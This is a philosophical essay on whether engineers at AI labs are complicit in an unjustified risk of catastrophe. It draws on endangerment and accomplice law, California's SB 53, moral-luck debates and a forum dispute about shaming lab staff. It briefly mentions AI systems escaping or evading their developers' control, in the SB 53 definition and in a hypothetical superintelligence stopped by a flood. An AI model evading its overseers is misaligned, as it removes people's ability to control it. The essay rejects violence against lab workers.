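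If Newport is right about superintelligence, Irene may be like the man who whistles. Her belief that there is a risk may be enough for Newport to blame her for being willing to gamble with everyone's lives, but he cannot call her complicit in imposing a risk of extinction if there is no such risk.

This comparison is fair only if Irene's belief is as foolish as the book. Beth, who had loaded her revolver with a blank by mistake, reasonably believed she might kill Adam, and Rowe thinks she wronged him. If Irene has good evidence for her fears, perhaps from models her lab has not released, she is more like Beth. If risk depends on the evidence people have, her lab is then imposing a real risk even if superintelligence turns out to be impossible. Newport suspects the labs' plans come from a belief in salvation through technology. If the staff's fears come from the same belief, they are weak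 evidence of danger. But unless Newport is almost certain that they do, he too should think there is some risk of extinction.

Newport's complaint about lesser harms does not depend on a risk of extinction. He has no objection to the coding agents that millions of software developers use every day, but he compares making unsupervised hacking agents more powerful to mounting Gatling guns on horses and letting them loose in Times Square. He thinks the labs could stop developing these hacking agents and lose almost none of the revenue they expect. If he is right, the labs are imposing an unjustified risk of serious harm, and an engineer who knowingly works on such agents can be complicit in imposing it. Tom's disbelief in superintelligence would not excuse him, because he has heard about the break-ins of 2026.

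## How the law treats risk without harm and help in creating it

Courts and legislatures have often had to decide whether people who endanger others without hurting them should be held legally responsible, and whether those who help them should be too. Criminal and civil courts have given different answers. These answers show what institutions have found workable. They don't prove what morality requires, because lawmakers must also consider evidence, cost and people's freedom to get on with their lives, and they don't suggest that ordinary work at an AI lab is a crime.

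### Crimes that need no injury

Hawaii once had separate laws against spreading dangerous diseases, storing explosives in populated areas and releasing dangerous animals. The commentary to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Reckless endangering in the second degree* explains that a single offence of endangering people made these separate laws unnecessary. Hawaii took the idea from the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), a template for state legislatures. The institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, adopted the Code in 1962, and it influenced 34 state codes over the next two decades.

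Under section 211.2 of the Code, a person commits a misdemeanour, or minor crime, by recklessly doing something that "places or may place another person in danger" of death or serious injury. Pennsylvania's statute, *Recklessly endangering another person*, uses the same wording. In Pennsylvania, the man on the night train would be guilty as soon as he pulled the trigger. Moriarty found an offence of this kind in about 60% of American states, usually with a maximum sentence of about a year.

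Under the Code, disregarding a risk is reckless only if it departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave, so the sober commuter is not reckless. A prosecutor must also show that the risk was unjustified, and a critic of the labs must show the same to defend premise 2.

Legal systems differ over whether anyone must actually have been in danger. In an English case, the defendant, Parker, set a fire in a semi-detached house and argued that he had endangered nobody because the neighbours turned out to be away. His argument failed because the offence required only that he was reckless about endangering life. New York's most serious endangerment offence requires conduct that "creates a grave risk of death to another person", according to the New York State Senate's *Reckless endangerment in the first degree*. In New York Courts' *People v Thompson*, the judges reversed a conviction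 because the woman the defendant had supposedly endangered was about three houses away and the shots went in the opposite direction.

Some states have a further offence for risking harm to many people at once. In New Jersey, recklessly creating a risk of widespread injury or damage is a crime "even if no such injury or damage occurs", according to the New Jersey Courts' jury instruction *Recklessly Risking Widespread Injury or Damage* (2005). In Pennsylvania, recklessly creating "a risk of catastrophe" by using fire, explosives or other dangerous means is a felony, according to the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *2017 Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes* (2017).

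The Environmental Law Reporter's *Commonwealth v. Scatena* (1985) summarises a case under the Pennsylvania law. The defendants had discharged large quantities of hazardous waste into an abandoned mine that drained into a major public water supply. The court upheld their convictions without requiring proof that the waste had harmed anyone or of precisely how large the risk was. It also didn't matter that the government had contained much of the pollution. Three of the seven judges dissented because they thought the prosecution had not proved that the defendants had foreseeably put the public at risk of catastrophic harm.

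Prosecutors may be reluctant to apply such a law to a whole industry. According to The Allegheny Front's *Climate change attorneys say a Pa. statute could be used to prosecute*, a law journal article proposed using it against large emitters of carbon dioxide, but several lawyers thought it would be hard to persuade prosecutors.

Endangerment offences fit an ex ante account well, since they hold people liable for a risk whether or not harm follows. But Hurd and Moore can also accept these offences, as punishment for culpability rather than for a wrong, so the offences alone do not show which account is right.

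### Help with a crime that never happens

Suppose a bank clerk sells the vault code to a would-be robber, who then loses his nerve and never tries to rob the bank. Under the traditional rule, the clerk is not an accomplice, because nobody has committed the robbery. Stewart's *Complicity* (2014) describes an alternative that treats helping as an inchoate offence, which is a crime, such as attempt, that is complete even if the harm it aims at or risks has not occurred. The clerk would then be guilty whether or not the robber used the code. Stewart notes that few legal systems define complicity itself this way, but a growing number have added separate offences of helping alongside the traditional rule.

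The Model Penal Code keeps the traditional rule but punishes people even when their help fails. Under section 2.06, someone who tried to help with a crime that takes place is an accomplice even if the help was useless. If the other person never commits or even attempts the crime, section 5.01(3), as reproduced in Open Casebook, makes anyone whose conduct was "designed to aid another to commit a crime" guilty of attempting that crime.

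Suppose the gun trader wants her customer's victim dead. If the customer loses the gun and kills with a knife instead, the Code makes her an accomplice to murder. If he leaves the gun in a drawer, she is guilty of attempted murder. This is closer to Yeager's proposal to judge helpers by the risks they take than to Kaiserman's, which distinguishes helping from trying to help. But a trader who wants only the money is guilty of neither crime, because the Code requires that her purpose be to help. Under the Hawaii State Legislature's *Criminal attempt; attempting to aid another*, a helper can be guilty even if the help could never have worked, as long as it would have worked if the facts had been as the helper believed.

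The law of England and Wales goes further. Sections 44 to 46 of the Serious Crime Act 2007 created three offences of encouraging or assisting crime, which apply whether or not anyone commits the crime. Section 44 covers people who intend to encourage or assist a crime. Section 45 covers those who believe that the crime will be committed and that their act will encourage or assist it. Section 46 covers those who believe their act will encourage or assist one or more of several crimes, without knowing which. The trader who wants only the money could therefore be guilty under section 45 once she sells a gun to a man she believes will use it to commit murder. Acting reasonably in the circumstances is a defence.

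The Act could even apply to the mechanic on Thursday evening, if he believes his customer will drive dangerously in the race. Dangerous driving is a crime whether or not anyone gets hurt, so the mechanic could be guilty of helping with a risk his customer has not yet taken. But a court would convict him of assisting an offence, not of dangerous driving. This result is close to Gardner's view that the mechanic is not yet an accomplice.

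### Accomplices to endangerment

Once the customer has raced past the bus stop, he is a principal who has endangered people, but it is unclear whether the law allows him to have an accomplice. Many American codes require accomplices to intend to help with the offence, and it sounds odd to intend that someone else be reckless. In 1984, the New Hampshire Supreme Court considered the case of a man named Etzweiler, who had lent his car to a drunk friend who then killed someone with it. As Moriarty reports, the court held that Etzweiler could not be an accomplice to negligent homicide, because he could not intentionally help with a crime that the driver did not know he was committing. The state's legislature later changed the law.

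The Alaska Court of Appeals' decision in *Riley v. State* (2002) shows how a court can avoid this difficulty. Richard Riley and Edward Portalla opened fire on a crowd of young people around a bonfire near Fairbanks, seriously wounding two. Nobody could prove whose bullets hit the victims, and the jury convicted Riley as an accomplice. He argued that an accomplice must intend the injury, as the same court had said in a 1991 case about a woman who called her husband to discipline their child and watched him whip the girl with an electric cord.

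The court decided that it had been wrong in 1991. An accomplice must intend to help with the dangerous conduct, which in Riley's case was the shooting. He need only have the state of mind about the injury that the crime itself requires, which here was recklessness. The judges pointed out that under the earlier rule, two men could recklessly fire into a crowd and kill someone, and both might escape a manslaughter conviction. If nobody could prove which of them had fired the fatal shot, the state would have to treat each as a possible accomplice and prove that he had intended to kill.

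The court found the same approach in much older cases. In one from 1921, several Ohio police officers shot at a target at the back of a saloon to test their marksmanship, and a bullet went through the wall and killed a passer-by. All the officers who took part were criminally responsible. The rule also matches Kadish's view of the pistol coach, who intended the shooting beside the footpath but not the death.

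A New York court had reached a similar conclusion about Abbott and Moon, who raced each other on a public street. Abbott hit a turning car and killed the three people in it. Moon hit nobody, but Moriarty reports that the court upheld his conviction as Abbott's accomplice because "his conduct made the race possible". A critic could make the same point about labs that each say they are racing only because the others are.

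In all these cases, somebody was hurt or killed. *State v. Garnica* (2004), decided by the Arizona Court of Appeals, comes closer to complicity in a pure risk. During a fight, someone fired about fifteen shots. Manuel Garnica told the police that his brother Jason had fired them all, while he stood beside Jason and handed him ammunition. One bullet killed an 18-year-old. Another lodged in the bonnet of a passing car with three people inside. The jury convicted Manuel of murder, assault and three counts of endangerment, one for each person in the car.

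Manuel appealed, arguing that nobody can be an accomplice to a crime of recklessness. The court disagreed and upheld his convictions because, even if he had not fired a shot, he had intentionally helped Jason keep shooting and had been at least reckless about the danger. The endangerment counts did not depend on the young man's death, so the same reasoning would have applied if every bullet had missed. The case is still an imperfect test of how courts treat risk without harm, because prosecutors might not have charged Manuel with helping to endanger people if nobody had died.

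The three separate counts are awkward for Hurd and Moore. If endangerment law punished only a reckless state of mind, it is not obvious why the number of people in a passing car should matter. A separate count for each person suggests that the brothers wronged each of them, though it may be a convenient way to measure how serious the shooting was.

Courts do not treat someone as an accomplice merely for being present. In *People v. Perniciaro*, the defendant was a passenger in a car that kept stopping behind a truck and getting in its way, while someone in his group threatened the complainant. The court found too little evidence to convict him of reckless endangerment because nothing showed that he had created a serious risk himself or intentionally helped the driver create one.

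A helper's liability also depends on what the helper knows. According to Leagle, Demetrius McGee drove down a street in Buffalo while his passenger fired at people, cars and homes. In *People v McGee* (2011), the New York Appellate Division upheld his convictions for attempted murder and reckless endangerment. In a later judgment, the New York courts found the evidence against another driver insufficient because it did not prove that the driver knew the passenger had a gun.

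It would be hard to use these precedents against an engineer at an AI lab. A prosecutor would have to prove that her lab's work departed grossly from law-abiding conduct, even though governments allow companies to develop AI. In Arizona, the prosecutor would also have to show a substantial risk of "imminent" death or injury, which is difficult if the danger lies in a system that nobody has built yet. A moral critic does not have to meet these requirements. The cases also undermine the claim that complicity in a risk makes no sense, because courts have applied the idea and found ways to limit it.

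### Why civil courts wait for an injury

In *Rothwell v Chemical & Insulating Co* (2007), the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, considered claims by workers whose employers had negligently exposed them to asbestos, which can take decades to cause disease. The workers had developed pleural plaques, patches of thickened tissue around the lungs that caused them no symptoms. The judges held that the workers could not sue over the plaques, the risk of future disease or their anxiety about it, because none of these counted as damage.

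American courts generally refuse damages for risk alone too, though some make defendants pay for medical check-ups. In *Ayers v Jackson Township* (1987), a town's landfill had contaminated residents' well water. New Jersey's highest court let the residents recover the cost of medical monitoring, but not damages for an increased risk of illness that nobody could quantify. The defendants in *Scatena* had also contaminated a water supply, but they were convicted without a precise figure for the risk.

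The main reason for the difference is the one Fried gives, that private lawsuits exist to compensate people for losses. Suppose a factory exposes 1,000 people to a 10% risk of an illness that would cost each sufferer £100,000. If the factory pays everyone for the risk now, each person gets £10,000. About 100 people will fall ill and be £90,000 short, while the other 900 will have been paid for an illness they never get. If the courts wait, the same £10 million can go to the people who fall ill. A criminal court has less reason to wait, because it can decide on a punishment without a loss.

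Tort law, the law of private lawsuits over wrongs such as negligence, therefore looks like an ex post account, but it supports that account only to a limited extent. In *Rothwell*, the workers lost because they had suffered no damage, not because their employers had behaved properly. Someone can think the employers wronged the workers by exposing them to asbestos and still think compensation should wait until a worker becomes ill.

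### The duty to prevent genocide

In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica. Bosnia and Herzegovina had already sued the state that later became Serbia, which had given the Bosnian Serbs money and weapons. Bosnia sued under the Genocide Convention, a 1948 treaty that requires states to prevent and punish genocide. In 2007, the International Court of Justice held that Serbia had not committed the genocide. It also rejected the charge of complicity, because nobody had proved that Serbia knew, when it supplied help, that the forces would use it for genocide. But the court held that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent genocide.

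According to the court, this duty begins as soon as a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. But the state is responsible for breaking the duty only if genocide takes place.

The first half of this rule fits an ex ante account, because what a state must do depends on the risk at the time. The second half fits an ex post account. Suppose two governments each learn that a militia they support is planning genocide, and both do nothing. One militia carries out its plan, but the other disbands the night before because its commander dies of a heart attack. Under the court's rule, only the first government has breached its duty to prevent genocide, although both behaved the same way.

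The court's rule about prevention is understandable because the duty it covers is to prevent an event. A lifeguard who falls asleep on a day when nobody gets into trouble has not failed to prevent a drowning, but he has failed to keep watch, and his employer could dismiss him for it. Similarly, a lab that gambles with everyone's lives without causing a catastrophe has not failed to prevent one, but it may still have broken a duty not to take the gamble. Premise 1 asserts the second kind of duty, so the court's rule does not count against it.

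The judgment also bears on replaceability. The court said that a state cannot excuse its failure to act by showing that its own efforts would not have been enough, because several states acting together might succeed where one would fail. But it ordered no compensation, since nobody had shown that Serbia could have averted the massacre.

### California's law on frontier AI

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (Senate Bill 53) applies the idea of catastrophic risk to frontier labs. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

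The definition covers only incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it. The threshold of 50 people is far below the extinction that Coxon and Hubinger fear, so a lab could create a catastrophic risk under the Act without endangering humanity.

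The Act mainly requires openness and does not prohibit labs from imposing such risks. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and developers must report critical safety incidents to the state.

The Act also forbids labs to retaliate against certain employees who report a danger, even if no one has been hurt yet. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the lab's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" because of a catastrophic risk, or that the lab has violated the Act.

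This protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably includes many safety researchers but may leave out an engineer like Nadia. The Act protects reports to California's attorney general, to federal authorities and to certain people within the company, but not public warnings like the one Coxon posted on X. Employees who aren't covered would have to rely on other laws, such as California's general whistleblower protections.

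## What changes if the catastrophe happens, or never does

Irene is the engineer who thinks superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone and that her lab has no good reason to build it. Suppose that the lab really is imposing an unjustified risk, that her code adds to it, and that she stays for another five years. Three things might happen after that.

In the first future, the lab finishes a superintelligence that uses Irene's code, and it kills everyone. In the second, the lab finishes the same system, but a flood destroys the data centre just as the system is about to escape. People find out how close it came, and nobody builds another. In the third, the system never threatens anyone. Researchers later prove that people could always have kept control of systems like it, though the best evidence in Irene's time had pointed to a 10% risk.

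She does the same work in each future, with the same beliefs and for the same pay.

### Complicity in the risk and in the harm

On an ex ante account, the lab wronged people by running the risk. Irene was complicit in that wrong before anyone could know about the flood, and the flood did not change what she had helped the lab to do. In the first future, the catastrophe also makes her complicit in eight billion deaths. On an ex post account, she can be complicit only in the deaths.

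The third future is harder to judge because the answer depends on what a risk is. If a risk depends on the evidence available, the lab imposed one, and Irene was as complicit in it as she was in the second future. But if it is a fact about the system itself, the lab imposed no risk, so she was not complicit in anything. The first view looks better, as it did with Beth and her blank, because the lab had only the evidence to go on.

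The answer would be different if her fears had rested on bad evidence, like those of the man who whistled. A danger can also be smaller than people thought and still be serious. If the true chance of killing all eight billion people were one in 1,000, the expected death toll would be eight million.

Survivors may never learn whether they were lucky or safe unless something as revealing as the flood occurs. Suppose someone initially thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10% or zero. After everyone survives, she should still think there is a 47% chance that it was 10%, because a 10% risk usually doesn't end in catastrophe. Survival alone would therefore do little to clear the lab or its staff.

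### The lorry driver and the baby in the bath

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) retells Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Williams thought there was still "something special about his relation to this happening". A passer-by can wish that the child had lived, but only the driver can wish that he himself had acted differently, and he may want to make amends to the parents. Williams called this feeling agent-regret. Tom, the engineer who had good reason to think his lab's systems were harmless, might feel it if AI took permanent control of the world and he survived.

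In *Moral Luck*, Nagel (1979) considers a driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and he can't stop in time, he will blame himself for the death. He would have only a little to reproach himself for if no child had appeared, though he was equally negligent either way and had no control over the child. Nagel calls it moral luck when a significant aspect of what people do depends on things outside their control and we judge them for it anyway. He thinks judging people this way is hard to defend, because it seems obvious that they are to blame only for what they control, but he doesn't think we can simply stop.

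Another of his examples is closer to Irene's situation. Someone leaves a bath running with a baby in it, remembers, and runs upstairs. On the way up, he knows that if the baby has drowned he has done something awful, and that otherwise he has merely been careless. Irene may spend years not knowing whether she has done something awful or merely been careless.

Nagel thinks success can justify some risky acts but not others. It would justify revolutionaries, who bear responsibility for pointless suffering if they fail. The people who run the lab might hope that a good outcome would vindicate them too, and if their superintelligence cured cancer, people would probably make the comparison. But Nagel adds that some acts are "so risky, that no results can make them all right", and endangering everyone alive without a good enough reason seems a clear example.

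Nagel also suggests that in cases of negligence and attempted crime, we seem to blame people in proportion to their fault multiplied by the seriousness of the outcome. This cannot be literally right for extinction. It would make a technician whose moment of inattention killed eight billion people worse than any murderer in history. It would also mean that Irene deserves no blame for five years of recklessness if nobody dies, although Nagel thinks a drunk driver who hits nobody deserves some.

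### Responsible for more, or more to blame?

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman has a simpler answer, which Rolffs (2023) explains in *Resultant moral luck and the scope of moral responsibility* with two assassins. Marry shoots Fred dead. Harry, who is just as determined, takes the same shot, but a bird flies into the path of his bullet. Only Marry is responsible for a death, so the two differ in what Zimmerman calls the scope of their responsibility, but he thinks they are equally blameworthy. On his view, Irene is responsible for far more if the catastrophe happens than if it never does, but she is equally to blame either way.

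Alexander, Ferzan and Morse (2009) say much the same about punishment in *Only Culpability, Not Resulting Harm, Affects Desert*, where they call the harm "immaterial to what the actor deserves". In an example from their book that roughly matches Irene's three futures, a driver speeds round a blind bend and kills the people in an oncoming car, just misses them, or meets no car at all. Simons writes in *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?* that Alexander, Ferzan and Morse would punish the driver equally in all three cases. They also ask why, if bad results add to people's blame, unexpected good results don't reduce it.

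Keeping luck out of blame altogether is difficult. Suppose Ivan applied for Irene's job with the same beliefs and would have done everything she did, but the lab hired her because his train made him late for the interview. Zimmerman's view implies that Ivan is as blameworthy as Irene, even though he is responsible for nothing. Alexander and colleagues can avoid this conclusion because they treat luck in people's opportunities differently from luck in results. But the philosophers Michael Moore and Robert Hartman doubt that there is a principled place to draw such a line. If a late train can spare Ivan some blame, it is unclear why a flood can't spare Irene some.

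The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments by Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery on how outcomes affect blame. Participants who compared two stories that differed only in their outcome tended to blame both characters equally. Participants who read just one story blamed the character more when the outcome was worse, almost entirely because they thought he had been more negligent. This suggests that people who lived through a disaster would exaggerate how careless the lab's staff had been. After a lucky escape, people might make the opposite mistake and decide that the staff had never been reckless.

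### The case for blaming the unlucky more

Lamond, in *Criminal Culpability and Moral Luck*, gives perhaps the best defence of the view that results matter. He thinks opponents who appeal to control confuse lacking complete control over an outcome with having none. A gunman cannot rule out a bird flying into the bullet's path, but he decides whether to fire, and his victim would not have died if he hadn't. He has therefore killed someone, which an assassin who misses has not done.

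Gardner (2004), in *The Wrongdoing that Gets Results*, supports the first part of this with an everyday example. A man who presses the wrong button on his phone and rings his mother on her birthday has done something he had reason to do, without trying to. So reasons to succeed differ from reasons to try. If duties work the same way, people have a duty not to kill as well as a duty not to take unreasonable risks with other people's lives. Irene and her colleagues would breach both duties in the first future, but only the duty about risk if the flood came in time.

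They would not necessarily be more to blame. The legal philosopher Andrew Simester agrees that killing is a worse wrong than endangering someone, but he argues that a wrongdoer's blameworthiness depends on how badly he responded to the reasons he had when he acted, which a later death cannot change. Lamond replies that someone about to take a deadly risk could then console himself that he will be no more to blame if it kills somebody. That does seem an odd comfort. Lamond argues that a person who knows why the risk is wrong and takes it anyway also accepts the chance of becoming guilty of something worse, so he cannot complain if that happens.

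In *Crime, Culpability and Moral Luck*, Walen (2010) defends a similar principle, that people have to accept the results of their own luck. If two people invest with equal care and only one makes money, the other cannot demand half the profit. Likewise, someone who wrongly endangers others may have to answer for any harm that results.

Zimmerman could grant all this and point out that Irene accepted the same risk however things turn out. Her willingness to risk becoming a killer is a good reason to blame her, but it cannot explain why she deserves more blame if she does become one. Lamond shows that she would have no right to complain if people blamed her more, but not that they should.

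Even so, something would be wrong with a person who recklessly helped cause a flood, survived it, and felt no worse than if it had never come. In *The Moral of Moral Luck*, the philosopher Susan Wolf accepts that there is a case for blaming equally reckless people equally, whether or not they cause harm, but she calls the idea that they should see themselves as being in the same position "positively eerie". She thinks there is a virtue in taking more responsibility for the consequences of one's actions than justice demands, much as a generous person gives more than she owes. This virtue may be all that Zimmerman's account lacks.

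Despite their dispute, Lamond and Zimmerman can agree that Irene is already to blame in the second future for helping to run the risk. Lamond holds that outcomes make people more blameworthy, but that their blameworthiness does not start with the outcome. He and Zimmerman can say the same about Irene in the third future, since she had good reason to believe there was a risk.

### What an accomplice owes now

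After an ordinary crime, what the wrongdoer must do next depends heavily on the outcome. Rolffs points out that Marry should turn herself in for murder and pay for Fred's funeral. Harry owes Fred's family no funeral, because Fred is alive. After extinction, no one would be left to compensate or surrender to. If people survived a permanent loss of control, Irene could tell them what had happened, but she could not restore their power to decide their own future. An accomplice to a risk this large therefore has to do nearly everything that matters before the outcome.

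This is true whoever is right about luck, because people who think results are irrelevant to blame can still accept a duty to minimise the risk of doing harm. Suppose the unsafe scaffolding that the foreman signed off has stood for ten days and is due to stand for twenty more. He can't undo the first ten days, but he can reduce the remaining risk by having the missing ties fitted, warning the people who walk underneath, or refusing to sign the next inspection sheet. If he resigned and said nothing, the pavement would be as dangerous as before.

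Irene can likewise reduce the risk, disclose it, object or leave. She might reduce it by moving from work that makes models more capable to work that makes them safer, or by holding back code until someone has tested it properly. But she should check that her new work does not free someone else to do the dangerous work faster.

She should report what she knows about the danger to people who can act on it, starting with her managers if she can trust them and going to regulators if she cannot. It may also be right to warn the public, who bear the risk. Publishing the details of a dangerous method would be a mistake, because it could help another developer use it.

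If Irene thinks a safety test is inadequate, she should object by saying so in writing and refusing to approve the model, not just feel uneasy in private. Her refusal may fail, but it makes the managers decide openly whether to overrule her.

If none of this works, and she would add more danger by staying than she could remove, she should leave. She would then contribute nothing further, but her code would remain in the lab's models. She may still have to speak up about what she knows, just as the foreman would have to warn people about the scaffolding after he resigned.

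How much she owes depends on how much she can do and how much she has contributed. A research director who can delay a training run owes more than a payroll clerk who can only write a letter. Someone like Tom, whose ignorance has excused him so far, acquires these duties once he learns that the danger is real, even though he has nothing to apologise for.

### Shaming people before anything has happened

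In 2025, a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum long used to debate AI risk, called on readers to shame and ostracise the people developing artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people). He included safety researchers at the labs, whom he accused of making a dangerous business look respectable. He argued that nobody would believe warnings about extinction from people who refused to condemn those causing the danger. He thought that ten years of friendly persuasion had failed, and that high salaries were helping employees ignore their consciences. He wanted readers to welcome back those who left and told the public what they had seen.

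Other contributors supported some of this but objected to calling individuals evil. One would condemn the work and the companies' goals in the strongest terms, but thought condemning the people who do the work makes it harder for them to change their minds gradually. Another said that someone who does a terrible thing in one setting might behave well in most others. He also worried about being wrong, because ostracising someone does damage that an apology may not repair.

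A researcher who worked on alignment at OpenAI joined the discussion and said he had his job because he took the risk seriously. He doubted that shaming would deter people like him, found the thread's comparisons with Nazis abhorrent, and thought radicals often set back their own causes. One critic replied that people who think the labs might kill everyone are bound to see the work as a historic wrong. The critic added that he respected lab employees who at least treated their jobs as a momentous responsibility.

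The call for stigma is right that people can deserve blame before a catastrophe happens. But its argument about sincerity is weak. A woman can sincerely think her brother's drinking will kill someone on the road, and take his keys and beg him to stop, without wanting the whole town to shun him.

Stigma would also treat Irene, who knows that she is helping to endanger people, the same as Tom, who has good reason to think that he isn't, and the same as a researcher whose work makes everyone safer. A critic who wants to blame individuals should find out what they know and do, and tell them what would change the verdict. That makes the offer to welcome people back the best part of the proposal, though it would be more useful at the start than after months of ostracism. Critics who try to ruin someone's reputation on uncertain evidence are also taking a risk with that person's life, and regret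 won't be enough if they turn out to have misjudged them.

### No licence for force

Complicity in a risk justifies criticism and creates duties to reduce the danger. It does not justify force against anyone, including assaults on or threats against lab employees, their managers or their families, or attacks on their homes or offices.

Blame alone never licenses violence. The drunk driver who gets home safely deserves blame, but his neighbours may not beat him up for it.

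The night train example does not justify violence against people who build AI. Another passenger could have used force to stop the man from pulling the trigger because he was about to attack a particular person and there was no time to call for help. An engineer at her desk is not about to kill anybody, and hurting her would not make the world safe from AI, because the lab and its rivals would carry on. Her attacker would be certain to harm her, on the basis of a disputed estimate of the risk. If that were permissible, anyone whose estimate was high enough could decide for himself to attack people who worked in the industry.

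People who believe the labs are risking everyone's lives can campaign, protest peacefully, go to court and press for laws that restrict the labs. A government may stop a lab from training a dangerous model without giving anyone permission to attack the people who work there.
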